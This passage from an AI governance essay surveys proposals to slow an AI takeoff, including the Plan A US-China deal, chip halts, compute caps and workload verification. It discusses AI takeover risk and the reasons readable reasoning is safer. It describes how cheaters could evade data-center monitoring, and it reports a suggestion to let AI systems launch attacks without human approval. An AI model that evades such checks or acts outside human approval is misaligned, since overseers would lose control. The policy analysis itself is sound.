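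The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a much larger trade of this kind, which it calls Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the project's announcement.

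Under Plan A, chip production continues while software progress is on hold. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's figures that compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the takeoff would be about 25 times as fast as without Plan A, so one that would have lasted a year would last two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the takeoff would be about 600 times as fast and last about a day. Companies would also have a store of published but forbidden algorithms, which a cheater could install at once.

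The one-day figure is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that compressing a year into a day would require getting around nearly every bottleneck immediately, with no time to learn from failures. Long experiments are one bottleneck. But even a fivefold speedup would shorten a year to about ten weeks.

### Growing hardware or growing software

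Plan A's safeguard against a collapse is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular permission messages from the other. A country that detects a secret takeoff stops sending the messages and destroys the other country's data centers.

Forethought doubts that a government would actually retaliate. Detection might take days, during which the cheater could copy its models elsewhere. The country that retaliated would lose its own data centers too, and eventually its chip factories and robots. China would also go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. That would avoid the hesitation, but no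 person would be able to check for a false alarm before the attack.

Forethought proposes instead to ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Its best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. If software turns out to be the more dangerous route, governments can allow more chips later, although building them takes time. If they let hardware grow first and then find that verification does not work, they would have to destroy very valuable factories and data centers, which people would resist.

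The best argument for growing hardware is that it probably produces safer AI. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, and they have less reason to use smaller, more efficient models that reason in internal numbers people cannot read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal.

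The case for halting chip production depends largely on which kind of takeoff would otherwise happen. A halt is much more attractive if takeoff would be compute-bound, because Plan A would supply the missing compute, and a breakdown of the deal could then cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. If a software-only takeoff would happen anyway, a chip halt can't prevent it, and both plans rely on controlling software. Forethought leans toward starting with software but is unsure which route is safer.

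### Limits on what installed chips do

Domestic rules could come sooner than a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options.

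| Option | Example | Weakness the proposal admits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | Companies could store up training data, and human engineers could still improve efficiency |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Gains most of its time before AI reaches the most dangerous levels |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
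| Risk ceiling | About a 1% chance of AI takeover a month | Companies could pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could abuse the system |

All four can work without a shortage of chips. The rule about older models is also suitable when the kind of takeoff is uncertain, because it slows a fast software loop a lot and has much less effect if AI contributes little to research.

Chip limits could prolong the effect of a cap on the share of compute that goes to improving AI capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in that category, so a 15% cap cuts this research compute 4.3-fold. But if the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to its old level in about a year. Slower growth in the number of chips would delay that return. Larsen and Dean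 estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they call "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate a more durable agreement.

A requirement to do safety research does not necessarily gain time either. In the model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), it delays new capabilities if the compute is taken from capability research, but not if it is taken from customers. Even when the compute is taken from customers, safety research done early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline case, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works.

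Chan and colleagues suggest more selective tools. Data center operators and AI companies could prepare to pause particular automated research workloads while leaving chatbots running. Governments could also limit how much AI capabilities increase within a given period. Such a limit would apply whether chips or software caused the increase, but it would need a measure of capability that companies cannot easily game.

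### Checking what a data center is doing

These rules work only if someone can tell whether chips are being used for research or to serve customers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit short of switching the chips off requires verified figures on how companies use their compute. Otherwise, a company could obey the rule on most of its chips and break it on the rest.

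Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check the totals. The longer version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), estimates that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows.

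An international agreement has to withstand governments that cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two: checking that declared work is what the operator says it is, and checking that nobody is hiding other work or other data centers. They describe six largely independent methods:

- Security features inside the chips record what the chips do.
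- Network taps intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure power use and other physical signs. Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work and check that it accounts for all the computing the sensors suggest.
- Whistleblower programs reward and protect staff who report violations.
- Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

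The last three could start with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal or skilled liars. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until there is substantial further research. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that this was still true in December 2026. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably require shutting down data centers. Domestic rules are easier to check, and the AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside US companies would be enough.

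The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They suit large training runs but are less suited to a late software-only takeoff, because better algorithms might let dangerous research run on fewer chips and the fastest phase might be over within weeks.

### Costs and abuse

Slowing AI delays its benefits, such as new medicines, as well as its dangers. A 2026 report by the US think tank IFP supports some preparation but says that nobody should take a decision to slow AI lightly. It also warns that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. After the sufficiency point, such a ban could delay many of AI's benefits without preventing a software-only takeoff.

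Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favored one. Equal compute caps make this harder because a breach is easier to prove than a biased risk assessment. Plan A would give governments far more power. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and submit to inspections, and either the US or China could eventually halt the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends this by comparing it to the regulation of everyday products. That comparison fits the inspections better than it fits a foreign government's power to switch off the chips.

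It is also unclear who would make the decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see and destroy compute but includes almost no procedures for making joint decisions.

Rivals are the other main worry. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped, so a US-only pause could not last much longer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage would last longer in a compute-bound takeoff than in a software-only one, where China could use stolen algorithms to make up for some of its shortage of chips. Plan A would shrink the US advantage by letting China nearly catch up. Forethought fears that if the deal then failed, China could win the race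 and place the world under a single dictator.

### Agreeing on rules before a software-only takeoff

Suppose that, in the 17-month calculation, a government starts drafting a law when software progress reaches twice today's pace. If the law takes a year to pass, it passes about four months after progress reaches ten times today's pace. The government would also need trained auditors, access to company records and a way to identify research workloads.

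The AI Futures Project says the US government could impose a pause today with little preparation. A reader of its proposal replied that no existing law explicitly mentions compute allocation or capability caps, so agencies would have to stretch old powers or wait for Congress. This is a strong reason to pass the law now rather than start late, with limits that take effect only when agreed signs appear. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, which requires companies to report how much of their research AI does.

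Choosing when to trigger strict limits is difficult. The AI Futures Project is confident that they should begin by roughly the time AI can fully automate software engineering. But it warns that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree it has reached that one. It therefore wants trials to start immediately, including a rule that reserves 5% to 20% of compute for safety research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that policymakers will probably try to slow AI at some point anyway, and will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one.

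Agreeing on limits may also get harder once a takeoff begins. Before then, several companies or countries may think they could lose the race, so each has a reason to accept limits on all of them. Once one is clearly ahead, it has more to give up, and its rivals have less time to check whether it is keeping its word. Negotiators could use the years of construction in a compute-bound takeoff to work out the limits and how to check compliance, whereas in a software-only takeoff the leader's advantage would grow every month while they negotiated.
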